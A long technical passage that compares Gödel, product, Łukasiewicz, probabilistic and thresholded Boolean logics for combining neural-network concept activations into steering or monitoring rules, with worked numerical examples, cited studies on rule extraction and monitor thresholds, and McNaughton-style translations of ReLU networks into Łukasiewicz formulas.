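Using a rule for inference requires finding the minimum value b of B when A has value a and "if A then B" has value c. By definition, the residuum is at least c exactly when a ∗ c is at most b, so b is at least a ∗ c. With A at 0.7 and the rule at 0.9, B is at least 0.7 in Gödel logic, 0.63 in product logic and 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.6 in Łukasiewicz logic.

Probability theory gives the Łukasiewicz bound if the rule is the material implication "not A, or B". B can be false only if A is false, which has probability 0.3, or if the rule is false, which has probability 0.1. The probability that B is false is therefore at most 0.4, so the probability that B is true is at least 0.6.

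If 0.9 is instead the probability of B given A, the probability that both hold is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The probability of B is then between 0.63 and 0.93, because B can also hold without A. A logic program usually treats B as false unless some rule derives it, so with only this rule it would assign B a probability of exactly 0.63.

The bounds of 0.6 and 0.63 differ because the first treats 0.9 as the probability of the material implication and the second treats it as the conditional probability of B given A. If the conditional probability is 0.9, A holds without B in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% of cases. The material implication then has probability 0.93, and the Łukasiewicz formula also gives 0.7 + 0.93 − 1 = 0.63. An operator who writes "0.9" next to a rule should therefore record which probability it is.

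Inferring one concept from another can change whether the steering rule fires. Suppose "names a drug" has a readout of 0.95 for the example message, and the rule that it implies "medicine" has a value of 0.9. Product logic then gives "medicine" a value of at least 0.855, above its readout of 0.7. If the operator accepts the higher value, the product with "asks for a dose", which has a readout of 0.6, rises from 0.42 to 0.51. This passes the threshold of 0.5, so the steering rule fires. In Łukasiewicz logic, "medicine" rises to 0.85, but the conjunction reaches only 0.45 and the steering rule does not fire.

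Rules can also form a chain, where the conclusion of one is the condition of the next. The table gives the last concept's lowest possible value after five rules at 0.9.

| Reading of the five rules | First concept at 1 | First concept at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel residuum | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Product residuum | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Łukasiewicz (both versions) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Gödel material implication | 0.90 | 0.90 |
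| Product material implication | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Probability of a material implication | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Conditional probability | 0.59 | 0.41 |

With the Gödel and product material implications, the conclusion of a chain can be truer than the concept the chain started from. For example, if A is at 0.7 and the Gödel implication from A to B is at 0.9, then max(0.3, b) = 0.9, so B must be at 0.9. These two implications may serve as constraints, but they are a poor basis for inference.

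Multiplying along a chain, as in the last row, is safe only if each conditional probability still holds given everything already known about the message. Rules measured over many messages may not meet this condition. For example, penguins are birds, and perhaps 90% of birds fly, but multiplying 1 by 0.9 does not give the probability that a penguin flies, because the 90% applies to a bird about which nothing else is known.

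### Adams's bound

B can be false only if at least one of its premises is false, and the same holds for the conclusion of any valid argument. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each is false. The conclusion's uncertainty, meaning its probability of being false, is therefore at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This is Suppes's theorem, used earlier for long conjunctions, and Ernest Adams built a logic on it.

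In the chain of five material implications starting from 0.7, the uncertainties are 0.3 for the first concept and 0.1 for each implication. They add up to 0.8, so the last concept has a probability of at least 0.2. Adams also showed that this bound is the best possible if the premises are consistent and all needed for the argument, because some probability distribution then makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to this sum.

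Adams and Levine conclude that reasoning from two, three or four nearly certain premises is unlikely to lead to a highly improbable conclusion. Reaching one takes many premises, as in a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. "This ticket will lose" has an uncertainty of only 0.001 for each ticket, but together the thousand statements imply that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false.

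Summing the premises' uncertainties gives a looser bound than necessary when one premise can stand in for another. Suppose "medicine" has probability 0.9, while "asks how much to take" and "asks how often to take it" each have 0.8. The operator wants to conclude that the message is about medicine and asks at least one of the two questions. The uncertainties sum to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5. But the conclusion still follows if either of the two question premises is dropped, and a refined version of the theorem gives each of them half weight. The bound falls to 0.3, so the conclusion has probability at least 0.7. This tighter bound is useful for rules over concept activations because operators often list several signs of the same thing.

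### Lewis's triviality result

Adams's bound applies to a rule read as a material implication, which is a statement with a truth value. For rules that describe what usually happens, conditional probability seems a better measure. David Lewis proved in 1976 that, apart from trivial cases, no statement "if A then B" has a probability that always equals the probability of B given A. Boylan and Mandelkern, in *Triviality and Tenability*, call this equality "the Thesis" and note that it seems right as a general claim about conditionals.

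Let A be "medicine" and B be "asks for a dose", with a measured joint probability of 0.52. Suppose the statement "if A then B" exists and the equality holds for every probability distribution, including those that result from learning something new.

1. Either B is true or it is false. The probability of "if A then B" is therefore its probability given B, times 0.6, plus its probability given not-B, times 0.4.
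2. After one learns B, the probability of B given A is 1. By the supposed equality, "if A then B" then has probability 1 as well.
3. After one learns not-B, the probability of B given A is 0, so "if A then B" has probability 0.
4. The probability of "if A then B" is therefore 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.6.

But the probability of B given A is 0.52/0.7 = 0.74. The two numbers could be equal only if A and B were independent, and the same argument applies to any two concepts for which "A and B" and "A and not B" are both possible.

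The result rules out treating 0.74 as the probability of another yes-or-no concept, though one can still calculate it and use it in a gate. If annotators label each message true or false for "if medicine, then asks for a dose", no probe trained on those labels can both be calibrated and match the conditional probability on every message.

One way around this comes from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who compared a conditional to a bet. Suppose someone bets that if a card is a club, it will be a king. If the card is a heart, the bet is off. Likewise, "if A then B" is true when A and B both hold, false when A holds without B, and void when A fails. The conditional probability is the share of true cases among those that are not void. In practice, the annotators would skip messages that aren't about medicine, as most people would when measuring how often a rule is right.

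Lewis's argument assumes that conditionals obey Boolean logic, so it does not apply to statements that can take a third truth value. *Indicative conditionals* extends the triviality results to a much wider class of conditionals, and treats the results' reliance on Boolean logic as a reason to look for a non-Boolean one.

### Contraposition and exceptions

In classical logic, "if it is a bird, it flies" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if it does not fly, it is not a bird". The equivalence also holds for the Łukasiewicz implication and for every material implication, as long as "not" means 1 − a. It fails for the product and Gödel residua. If "bird" has the value 0.7 and "flies" has the value 0.6, the product residuum gives 0.86 for the implication and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for its contrapositive. The Gödel residuum gives 0.6 and 0.3.

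Conditional probabilities can differ much more. In a bird park with 90 birds that fly, 9 penguins and one tortoise, the probability that a bird flies is 90/99, or about 0.91. The probability that an animal that doesn't fly is not a bird is 1/10. An operator who has measured how often a rule holds therefore can't assume that its contrapositive holds as often.

Exceptions are harder to handle, because adding a condition to the "if" side can never lower the value of a residuum or a material implication. The conjunction is at most as true as the original condition alone. If "birds fly" has the value 0.9 for an animal, then "birds that are penguins fly" has at least 0.9 for the same animal. Conditional probability allows the second value to be 0, as do logics of defeasible rules, in which "birds fly" means "typical birds fly" and some birds may not.

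Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2022), in *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks*, give weights to rules about the typical members of a concept. For example, typical birds fly (+20), have wings (+50) and have feathers (+50). Typical penguins are birds (+100), are black (+50) and do not fly (flying has weight −70). An animal's score for a concept is the sum of that concept's weights, each multiplied by the degree to which the animal has the corresponding property.

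Reddy is red, has wings and feathers, and flies, and its bird score is 120. Opus has wings and feathers but does not fly, and its bird score is 100. Reddy's penguin score is 100 − 70 = 30. Opus is a bird to degree 0.8 and black to degree 0.8, so its penguin score is 80 + 40 = 120. Opus is therefore a less typical bird than Reddy but a more typical penguin, and the rules about birds and penguins do not contradict each other.

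### A network as a set of defeasible rules

A unit in a neural network also computes the sum of weights times degrees from its inputs. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020) use this to translate a multilayer network into rules. Every unit becomes a concept, and its activation is the degree to which an input to the network belongs to that concept. A connection from unit j to unit k with weight w becomes the rule "typical k's are j's" with weight w. The rule goes from a unit to its input, the opposite direction to the signal. If a unit for "penguin" receives a strong positive signal from a unit for "black", the corresponding rule is "typical penguins are black".

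The network's activations provably satisfy these rules, in the sense that an input with a higher score for a concept always has a higher activation for it. The proof requires every unit's output to increase strictly with its weighted sum and to be greater than 0 and at most 1, as with the sigmoid. A weaker version allows outputs that stay flat over part of the range.

The translation loses some information, as they acknowledge. The rules fix the order of the activations but not their size, so any network with the same weights and a different strictly increasing output function also satisfies them. The 2022 paper excludes those other networks by also requiring each activation to equal the output function applied to the score. The rules then describe the network, but they are hardly simpler than it is.

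The practical benefit is being able to check other rules against it. In *A Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach to Verification and Explanation*, Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues (2023) took a small network that recognises happiness from 17 facial muscle movements, each present or absent, and tested the rule that typical happy faces show raised cheeks or raised corners of the mouth. Of all 131,072 possible inputs, 1,446 counted as typically happy, and four of these broke the rule. None of the four occurred in the data, so a test on photographs alone would have found no exception. Whether four impossible-looking faces matter depends on what the network is for.

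Searches of this kind can handle networks with hundreds of units, far fewer than a language model has. They also cover only typical inputs, meaning those with the highest activation for a concept. A rule about typical medical messages therefore does not apply to a message with a "medicine" activation of 0.7 when other messages reach 0.95. *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2025) builds its defeasible rules in a similar way, as material implications whose "if" side covers only typical cases. An operator can use such rules to audit what a readout has learned, but needs one of the other implications to draw a conclusion from an activation of 0.7.

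## Thresholded Boolean logic and what thresholding discards

Each concept has a threshold that determines whether an activation of, say, 0.7 counts as "present". An activation at or above the threshold becomes "true", and a lower one becomes "false". Ordinary truth tables then give the value of any compound statement.

All the laws of classical logic hold for thresholded values. "a and a" always has the value of a, and "a and not-a" is always false, because every statement is either true or false. Adding true concepts to a conjunction doesn't lower its value, so with a threshold below 0.6, a rule that requires ten concepts fires when each has an activation of 0.6. This can be a serious mistake if the activations are probabilities. If the ten concepts are independent, the probability that all are present is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The rule still fires because thresholding treats each concept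 as certain before the rule combines them.

### Setting a threshold

The simplest way to choose a threshold needs no labels. For each unit of an image classifier, Mu and Andreas use the value that 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed across every pixel of every test image. "True" then means that the unit is unusually active at that pixel, whatever it responds to. This works for a unit whose concept is still unknown, but not for a concept whose frequency is known. If 10% of messages are medical and only the top 0.5% of activations count as "medicine", the rule can label at most one in twenty medical messages correctly.

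With labelled data, an operator can set the threshold so that a chosen share of genuine cases passes. Goldberg and colleagues do this for single tokens, and their detectors worked best when only the top 5–10% of labelled tokens passed. In one text labelled "joy", many of the labelled tokens have activations no higher than those of unrelated tokens, so no threshold separates the two groups. A high threshold can still work for the whole text, because one token above it is enough to detect the concept. But this rule also produces more false alarms, so a threshold that is strict for tokens can be far too low for texts. If 2% of tokens without the concept exceeded the threshold, and tokens were independent, 87% of texts with 100 such tokens would contain at least one that did.

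Another common choice is the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positives that pass and the share of negatives that don't. This gives both groups equal weight, however rare the positives are. If higher activations are always stronger evidence, the best threshold is the activation that is equally common among medical messages and among non-medical ones. An activation at this threshold is no evidence either way, so if one message in ten is medical, a message at the threshold still has only a 10% probability of being medical. "True" then means "more likely to be medical than the average message", which is much weaker than "probably medical".

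Rozenfeld and colleagues set their thresholds by comparing true-positive and false-positive rates on held-out misuse conversations and on 20 checked dialogues for each element. Their rules for one language model raised false alarms on at most 2% of the harmless conversations written to resemble each kind of misuse. On two public collections of ordinary conversations, the rates were 8.8% and 0.8%. Part of the rise to 8.8% may come from counting an alarm from any of the nine sets of rules, but that would not explain the tenfold difference between the two collections. An operator should check thresholds on the kind of messages the system will receive.

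With calibrated probabilities, a proposition counts as "true" when it is probable enough to act on, and the losses from the two kinds of error determine that threshold. Suppose missing a request for a dose is nine times as bad as steering the model unnecessarily. For a message with probability p, the expected loss is 9p without steering and 1 − p with it, so the operator should steer when p is at least 0.1.

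However, these costs apply to the rule as a whole, so the threshold of 0.1 should apply to the joint probability rather than to each concept separately. If each concept is thresholded separately, two concepts with probability 0.1 both pass, although the probability that both hold is at most 0.1, and only 0.01 if they are independent.

### Equivalence with the minimum

If all concepts have the same threshold t, applying the threshold before evaluating a formula built from "and" and "or" gives the same result as evaluating the formula in Gödel logic and then applying the threshold to its value. The proof takes three steps.

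1. The smaller of a and b is at least t exactly when a and b are both at least t. So comparing min(a, b) with t gives the same verdict as thresholding a and b and then applying Boolean "and".
2. The larger of a and b is at least t exactly when at least one of them is. The same therefore holds for max(a, b) and Boolean "or".
3. Every longer formula joins shorter ones by "and" or "or". If the two methods agree on the shorter formulas, they also agree on the longer one, and they agree on single concepts by definition.

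For example, suppose the activations are 0.7 for "medicine", 0.6 for "asks for a dose" and 0.95 for "names a drug". The rule "medicine, and either asks for a dose or names a drug" has a Gödel value of min(0.7, max(0.6, 0.95)) = 0.7, which is above a threshold of 0.5. Thresholding the activations first gives "true, and either true or true", which is also true.

The Gödel value contains more information than one Boolean verdict because it is the highest common threshold at which the Boolean rule still fires. The steering rule has a Gödel value of 0.6 for the running message, so it fires at any common threshold up to 0.6 and at none above it. An operator who records the verdict at every common threshold can reconstruct the Gödel value.

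The product and Łukasiewicz t-norms do not have this property. If two concepts both have an activation of 0.7, thresholding each at 0.5 makes their conjunction true. But the product t-norm gives the conjunction a value of 0.49 and the Łukasiewicz t-norm gives it 0.4, both below the threshold.

With "or", the disagreement goes the other way. The survey by Marra and colleagues gives the example of three concepts that each have a value of 0.34. Under the Łukasiewicz "or", the values add up to 1.02, capped at 1, so "A or B or C" is completely true. With a threshold of 0.5, all three concepts are false, and so is the compound. This can happen when engineers train a network to satisfy a fuzzy formula and then round its outputs. The network may satisfy the fuzzy formula perfectly but break the original rule after rounding.

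A t-norm's "and" agrees with thresholding at t exactly when t ∗ t = t. This condition is necessary because two activations of exactly t both pass the threshold, so their conjunction must pass too. It is sufficient because if a and b are both at least t, then a ∗ b is at least t ∗ t = t, and if either is below t, so is a ∗ b. The minimum meets the condition at every threshold, while the product and Łukasiewicz t-norms meet it only at 0 and 1. The t-norm built earlier, with a copy of the product between 0.5 and 1, meets it at 0.5, which is why its long conjunctions stayed above 0.5.

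### Negation, implication and unequal thresholds

Adding "not" breaks the equivalence unless the threshold is 0.5. Suppose the common threshold is 0.3 and "fiction" has an activation of 0.4. In Boolean logic, the message counts as fiction, so "not fiction" is false. With the ordinary fuzzy negation, "not fiction" has the value 0.6, which also passes the threshold. The contradiction "fiction and not fiction" has a Gödel value of 0.4, so it passes too. At a threshold of 0.8, neither a concept nor its negation passes if the activation is between 0.2 and 0.8.

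At a threshold of 0.5, the two methods also agree on negation. *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search* (Daniele and van Krieken, 2025) proves this for a network's raw scores, before the sigmoid. Positive scores count as true and negative scores as false, "not" reverses the sign, and "and" and "or" take the minimum and maximum. For any formula built from these three operations, taking the signs first and applying Boolean logic gives the same result as computing the formula's score and taking its sign. The sigmoid maps a score of 0 to 0.5, so taking the sign of a raw score is equivalent to thresholding the activation at 0.5. The proof excludes scores of exactly 0, because 0 does not change when its sign is reversed.

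The theorem also suggests a way to handle other thresholds, including ones that differ between concepts. Suppose "medicine" has a threshold of 0.65 and "asks for a dose" has one of 0.4. A message with activations of 0.7 and 0.45 passes both, while one with 0.6 and 0.6 fails on "medicine". Their minimums are 0.45 and 0.6, so any gate on the minimum that admits the first message also admits the second.

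Subtracting each threshold from its activation to get a margin solves this. The message that passes has margins of 0.05 and 0.05, so its minimum is 0.05. The other has margins of −0.05 and 0.2, so its minimum is −0.05. The sign of the minimum matches the Boolean verdict for both messages, and "not" reverses the sign of a margin just as it reverses the sign of a raw score. An operator can therefore keep a graded value beside any Boolean rule without changing any verdicts. For the running message, with both thresholds at 0.5, the margins are 0.2 and 0.1, so the value is 0.1. The margins need to be comparable only if the operator wants to use the size of this value as well as its sign.

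Whether implication agrees with Boolean logic after thresholding depends on how it is defined. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), which also relies on the match between Gödel and Boolean verdicts, uses material implication, "not a or b". This agrees with Boolean logic at a threshold of 0.5 because it contains only "not" and "or". The Gödel residuum, which is 1 when a is at most b and equals b otherwise, can disagree. If "names a drug" (a) is at 0.4 and "medicine" (b) is at 0.2, both concepts count as absent, so the Boolean implication from a to b is true, but the residuum is 0.2, which counts as false. The residuum and Boolean implication disagree exactly when b is smaller than a and both are below the threshold.

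### Using the discarded values

Researchers who use Boolean rules sometimes also want a graded score, for instance to adjust a monitor's sensitivity without resetting every threshold. For conjunctions, Rozenfeld and colleagues propose the geometric mean of the elements' probabilities, which they argue drops sharply if any required element is missing.

The drop shrinks as the rule gets longer. If one element is at 0.05 and the others are at 0.95, the geometric mean is 0.22 for two elements, 0.36 for three and 0.71 for ten, so a long rule could pass a threshold of 0.5 with a required element nearly absent. The published rules largely avoid this problem because none joins more than three parts with "and". With this score, nearly all of them separated misuse from harmless conversations almost perfectly. This supports the claim that the Boolean results do not depend on one lucky threshold, but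 it does little to help choose between scores, since many others might do equally well on such an easy test.

It is less clear whether the exact size of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) unit's activation is worth keeping. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained SAEs whose units output only 0 or 1. The binary units were easier to interpret, but the SAEs reconstructed the network's internal states less accurately. The graded values therefore contain information about the internal state, though not necessarily about the concept people have matched to the unit.

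The gain in interpretability is also doubtful. Binary training produced more units that are active on a very large share of inputs and have no clear meaning. After Quirke and colleagues adjusted the interpretability scores for how often units are active, ordinary SAEs did slightly better than binary ones. Forcing units to be on or off during training differs from thresholding an existing readout, because the binary autoencoder can learn other directions to make up for the lost values.

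### Boolean descriptions of units

Boolean logic has been used for longer to describe what units respond to, a task in which nobody acts on a single value. Mu and Andreas found formulas for image units, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", by comparing the pixels where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% with the pixels that satisfy a formula according to human labels. The overlap score is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the unit is active on 1,000 pixels, the formula covers 1,500 and they share 500, the score is 500/2,000 = 0.25.

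Testing every formula would take too long, so the method uses a beam search. It first scores each of about 1,100 single concepts and keeps the best ten. It then joins each of these to every concept with "and", "or" or "and not", keeps the best ten of the new formulas, and repeats this up to a chosen length. For the unit that an earlier method had labelled "bullring", the score rose from 0.05 with one concept to 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten.

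The threshold limits these scores because it marks only 0.5% of all pixels as active. A formula that covers 5% of pixels can score at most 0.1, even if it includes every active one. The search therefore favours narrow formulas, and a low score may mean that the unit responds to only some instances of a common concept. Mu and Andreas instead set the threshold at 0 for a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, so the formulas describe when a unit is active at all. One unit was active mainly when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, a crude sign that the sentences contradict each other.

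A beam search can also discard the start of the best formula because that part scores badly on its own. The algorithm by La Rosa and Gilpin avoids this by calculating the highest score that any extension of each partial formula could reach. It drops a partial formula only when this limit is below a score that another formula is certain to reach, so it cannot lose the best one. On a dataset with 1,198 overlapping concepts, searching for formulas of up to three concepts took about 1.6 hours per unit, roughly as long as the original beam search.

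The beam search and the optimal algorithm returned different formulas for 9% of units in the image network ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet, which are also image networks. The optimal formulas fit only slightly better. Among the affected ResNet units, they raised the average score from 0.073 to 0.077. But the two formulas for a unit can differ in meaning. For one unit, the beam search found "(table OR sink) AND white", which scored 0.036. The optimal formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", which scored 0.040 and includes sinks of every colour.

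The two formulas sometimes had the same score. For one unit, the beam search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" and the optimal algorithm gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". These differ only for a ball pit in a dining room, which the dataset does not contain. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second formula because it does not rule out a combination that the data cannot test. An optimal formula is optimal only for the chosen concepts and threshold, and, as described earlier, a unit's best formula can change at lower activations.

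### A direct comparison on body parts

In 2022, Schwalbe and colleagues tested Boolean and fuzzy logic on the same readouts of eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles from two object detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. For each pixel, their monitor computed the degree to which a body part was present without a detected person, violating the rule that body parts belong to a person. It then averaged these values over windows of 33 by 33 pixels, about the size of a head, and used the highest average as the image's score. An image counted as faulty if the detector had missed people in at least half of the pixels of some window.

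The table shows three measures for each logic, with and without calibration of the body-part readouts. AUC is the AUROC used earlier, here for ranking faulty images above sound ones. F1 depends on the score at which the monitor raises an alarm, and "Best F1" is the highest F1 at any alarm threshold.

| | EfficientDet AUC | F1 at 0.5 | Best F1 | Mask R-CNN AUC | F1 at 0.5 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
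| Boolean | 0.671 | 0.421 | 0.749 | 0.619 | 0.146 | 0.455 |
| Boolean, calibrated | 0.676 | 0.411 | 0.749 | 0.620 | 0.144 | 0.458 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.690 | 0.557 | 0.752 | 0.632 | 0.282 | 0.462 |
| Łukasiewicz, calibrated | 0.695 | 0.592 | 0.755 | 0.632 | 0.295 | 0.461 |
| Product | 0.689 | 0.500 | 0.751 | 0.632 | 0.244 | 0.466 |
| Product, calibrated | 0.696 | 0.523 | 0.753 | 0.632 | 0.243 | 0.465 |

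At the default alarm threshold of 0.5, the fuzzy logics did much better than Boolean logic, probably because their "or" is more permissive. Suppose "arm" and "wrist" are both at 0.3 for a pixel and the detector finds no person there. The Łukasiewicz "or" gives "body part" a value of 0.6 and the product "or" gives it 0.51, but Boolean logic with a threshold of 0.5 makes it false. The F1 scores at the 0.5 alarm threshold follow the same order, with Łukasiewicz first and Boolean logic last.

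Once each method uses its best alarm threshold, the gap almost disappears. For EfficientDet, all six versions then have an F1 between 0.749 and 0.755. An operator with labelled data for tuning would gain almost nothing in F1 from fuzzy logic. Without such data, fuzzy logic has an advantage because its F1 falls less when the alarm threshold is far from the best one.

However, the similar best scores are weak evidence that the logics perform equally well. The share of faulty images was 27.7%, which fits the Mask R-CNN results. At that share, a monitor that raised an alarm for every image would have an F1 of 0.43, close to the best scores of about 0.46. For EfficientDet, a score based almost entirely on recall suggests that nearly 60% of the images were faulty, so constant alarms would have an F1 of about 0.74. Because the best F1 scores are so close to those of constant alarms, they could hardly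 show a difference between the logics.

Fuzzy logic does achieve a higher AUC than Boolean logic, by about 0.02 on EfficientDet and 0.01 on Mask R-CNN. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the Boolean version used the same threshold for the readouts and the final alarm. An operator could set the two separately, for instance requiring a readout of 0.5 for a body part but raising an alarm when only a fifth of a window breaks the rule.

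Schwalbe and colleagues also report that fuzzy logic does substantially better on a measure that mostly rewards precision. That holds for Mask R-CNN, where calibrated Łukasiewicz logic scored 0.492 and Boolean logic 0.421, but both scored 0.899 on EfficientDet. For another rule, that a detected person should have a body part, Boolean logic did better on EfficientDet once the alarm threshold was tuned, with an F1 of 0.118 against about 0.08 for the fuzzy logics. Only 0.03% of EfficientDet's boxes were false detections, so this result rests on few cases.

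The choice of implication mattered more than the choice between Boolean and fuzzy logic. All the results in the table use material implication. When Schwalbe and colleagues tried residua instead, the residua's instability near zero caused many false alarms, even after they set every body-part value below 0.005 to 0. That cut-off doesn't remove a value such as 0.02 on an empty patch of sky. Boolean logic with a threshold of 0.5 treats such a value as absent and produces no false alarm.

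Mask R-CNN was more consistent than EfficientDet under every version of the rule, so the choice of logic did not change how the two detectors ranked.

### Newer comparisons

More recent tests of t-norms mostly concern training. Takemura and Inoue trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from pairs labelled only with their sum. The rules of addition connected the digits to the sums, and the t-norm determined how the network was corrected when the sum was wrong. Digit accuracy was 91.7% with the product, 87.5% with the Łukasiewicz t-norm and 82.9% with the Gödel minimum. A mathematically identical version of the product, computed with logarithms, reached 90.5%, so differences of about one percentage point probably mean little.

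The minimum did worst because it corrects only the lowest output. Daniele and van Krieken show that training with Gödel logic therefore works as a search that changes one yes-or-no value at a time and can get stuck. They add random noise to help it escape. A steering rule doesn't train the network, so this result is no reason to avoid the minimum for finished readouts.

Research on search engines is a closer parallel to combining finished scores. An encoder scores each image or document for similarity to a query, and the engine has to handle queries such as "dog and giraffe" without retraining the encoder. Vexler, Idan and colleagues (2026) found in *NSFL* that encoders handle logical words badly. One encoder scored the same image 0.27 for "dog and giraffe" and 0.26 for "dog but not giraffe".

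Their method still uses the encoder's score for the combined query, but compares it with the scores for the separate words. In its basic form for two concepts, it subtracts the higher of the two single scores from the combined score, then adds the difference, which may be negative, to the combined score. The image had 0.35 for "dog" and 0.20 for "giraffe", so "dog and giraffe" falls from 0.27 to 0.27 − 0.08 = 0.19. In another example, "dog" had 0.35, "man" had 0.30 and "dog and man" had 0.44, which rises to 0.44 + 0.09 = 0.53.

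The value 0.53 is higher than either part, so no t-norm could produce it, and it depends on a third measurement, so the method is not truth-functional. The method ranked search results better than the standard ways of combining separate scores, including one that calibrated them first. Similarity scores are not concept activations, and a search engine only needs a good ranking, whereas a steering rule needs a yes or no for each message. Still, the result supports measuring a combination directly where practical, for instance with a third probe.

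## ReLU networks as formulas of Łukasiewicz logic

Tests on data have not clearly shown which logic best fits concept activations. Łukasiewicz logic seems to best fit the arithmetic inside neural networks, because ReLU, a function that many networks use, can express all of the logic's connectives.

That function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. SAE units and the hidden units of many other networks apply it to their weighted sums. A unit with weights of 1 for x and y and a bias of −1 outputs max(0, x + y − 1), which is exactly the Łukasiewicz conjunction when x and y are between 0 and 1. With "medicine" at 0.7 and "asks for a dose" at 0.6, the unit outputs 0.3.

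The other connectives are just as easy. "Not x" is 1 − x, which needs only a weight and a bias. "x or y" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), and "if x then y" is 1 − ReLU(x − y). Any Łukasiewicz formula can be turned into a ReLU network by composing these units. A network can also be turned into a formula, though this is less obvious.

### McNaughton's theorem

In 1951 Robert McNaughton proved that a function that takes n values between 0 and 1 and returns another such value is the truth function of some Łukasiewicz formula exactly when it is continuous and piecewise linear with integer coefficients. "Piecewise linear with integer coefficients" means that at every point the function equals one of finitely many expressions m₁x₁ + … + mₙxₙ + b, where every m and b is an integer.

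| Function of x and y | Does a Łukasiewicz formula compute it? |
|---|---|
| max(0, x + y − 1) | Yes |
| min(x, y) | Yes |
| 10x − 5, cut off below 0 and above 1 | Yes |
| x/2 | No, because 1/2 is not an integer |
| xy | No, because it is curved |
| 1 if x is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | No, because it jumps |

Every formula defines a continuous piecewise linear function with integer coefficients, because each connective is such a function and substituting one into another gives a function of the same kind. The other half of the theorem, that every such function has a formula, is harder to prove.

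Training rarely produces integer weights, but extensions of Łukasiewicz logic allow other coefficients. Rational Łukasiewicz logic adds an operator for each positive whole number n that divides a truth value by n. Its truth functions are the continuous piecewise linear functions with rational coefficients. A computer stores each weight with finitely many bits, which makes the weight rational, so this logic can express every stored ReLU network whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. A further extension allows real coefficients by adding operators that multiply a truth value by a real constant between 0 and 1. Neither extension can express xy, the product of two variables.

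### From a network to a formula

*Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) gives a procedure for finding the formula of a feedforward ReLU network with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. Two older procedures work only for functions of one variable.

A network with one input x and two hidden units can compute ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. If x is the degree to which a message is about medicine, the output measures how borderline the message is.

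Here x ⊙ y is Łukasiewicz conjunction, x ⊕ y is the matching "or", ¬x is 1 − x, and clip(t) is t clamped to [0, 1]. The procedure has three steps.

1. Replace each ReLU with clipped units, whose outputs can serve as truth values. The input to the first unit, 2x, can reach 2, so ReLU(2x) becomes clip(2x) + clip(2x − 1). The input to the second never exceeds 1, so ReLU(2x − 1) becomes clip(2x − 1). The network's output is then clip(2x) − clip(2x − 1).
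2. Find a formula for each clipped unit by removing one variable at a time. If r is what remains of a sum after taking away one x, then clip(r + x) = (clip(r) ⊕ x) ⊙ clip(r + 1). For 2x, r is x, which gives (x ⊕ x) ⊙ 1, or simply x ⊕ x. For 2x − 1, r is x − 1, which gives (0 ⊕ x) ⊙ x, or x ⊙ x. The output unit subtracts one value v from another value u, and the same rule gives u ⊙ ¬v.
3. Substitute the hidden units' formulas for u and v. The result is (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x).

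At x = 0.7, x ⊕ x is 1 and x ⊙ x is 0.4, so the formula has the value 1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.6. The network also outputs 1.4 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.6. In Boolean logic, the same formula reduces to "x and not x", which is always false.

The variable x occurs four times in the formula. If the network's output feeds into a second copy of the network, each x becomes a copy of the whole formula, which gives 16 occurrences. A chain of s copies gives 4ˢ occurrences, or 1,024 for five copies. A network with a single hidden layer can compute the same function, but the formula extracted from it is far longer, and its length grows like 2 to the power 2ˢ⁺¹. Even a single clipped unit can produce a long formula. If the absolute values of its integer weights add up to m, the formula can have up to 2ᵐ − 1 occurrences of variables, or about a million for m = 20.

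### Different networks, different formulas

Networks that compute the same function can yield different formulas. For example, one network that computes the larger of x and y yields y ⊕ (x ⊙ ¬y), and another yields x ⊕ ¬(¬y ⊕ x). In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) proved that two networks compute the same function for all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms of the logic can turn one network's formula into the other's in finitely many steps.

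The theorem covers feedforward ReLU networks with integer weights, and its extensions cover rational and real weights. The networks must also be free of certain redundancies. Every hidden unit must be active for some inputs and inactive for others, no two units in a layer may compute the same function, and every unit must influence the next layer.

An engineer can use a ReLU network's formula to prune the network. For example, if part of the network computes (¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y), the engineer can use the axioms to reorder this as (x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (y ⊙ ¬y), which is always 0, and delete that part. Zhang and Bölcskei also consider networks whose inputs take only finitely many values. If every input is 0 or 1, the axiom x ⊕ x = x also holds, and the logic becomes Boolean.

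Values inside a network can be negative or greater than 1. Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026), in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, allow any real values and convert them to truth values by choosing a range from −k to k and mapping each value v to (k + v)/(2k). With this scaling, ReLU networks with rational weights have the same expressive power as Rational Pavelka logic, which is Łukasiewicz logic with an added constant for every rational truth value.

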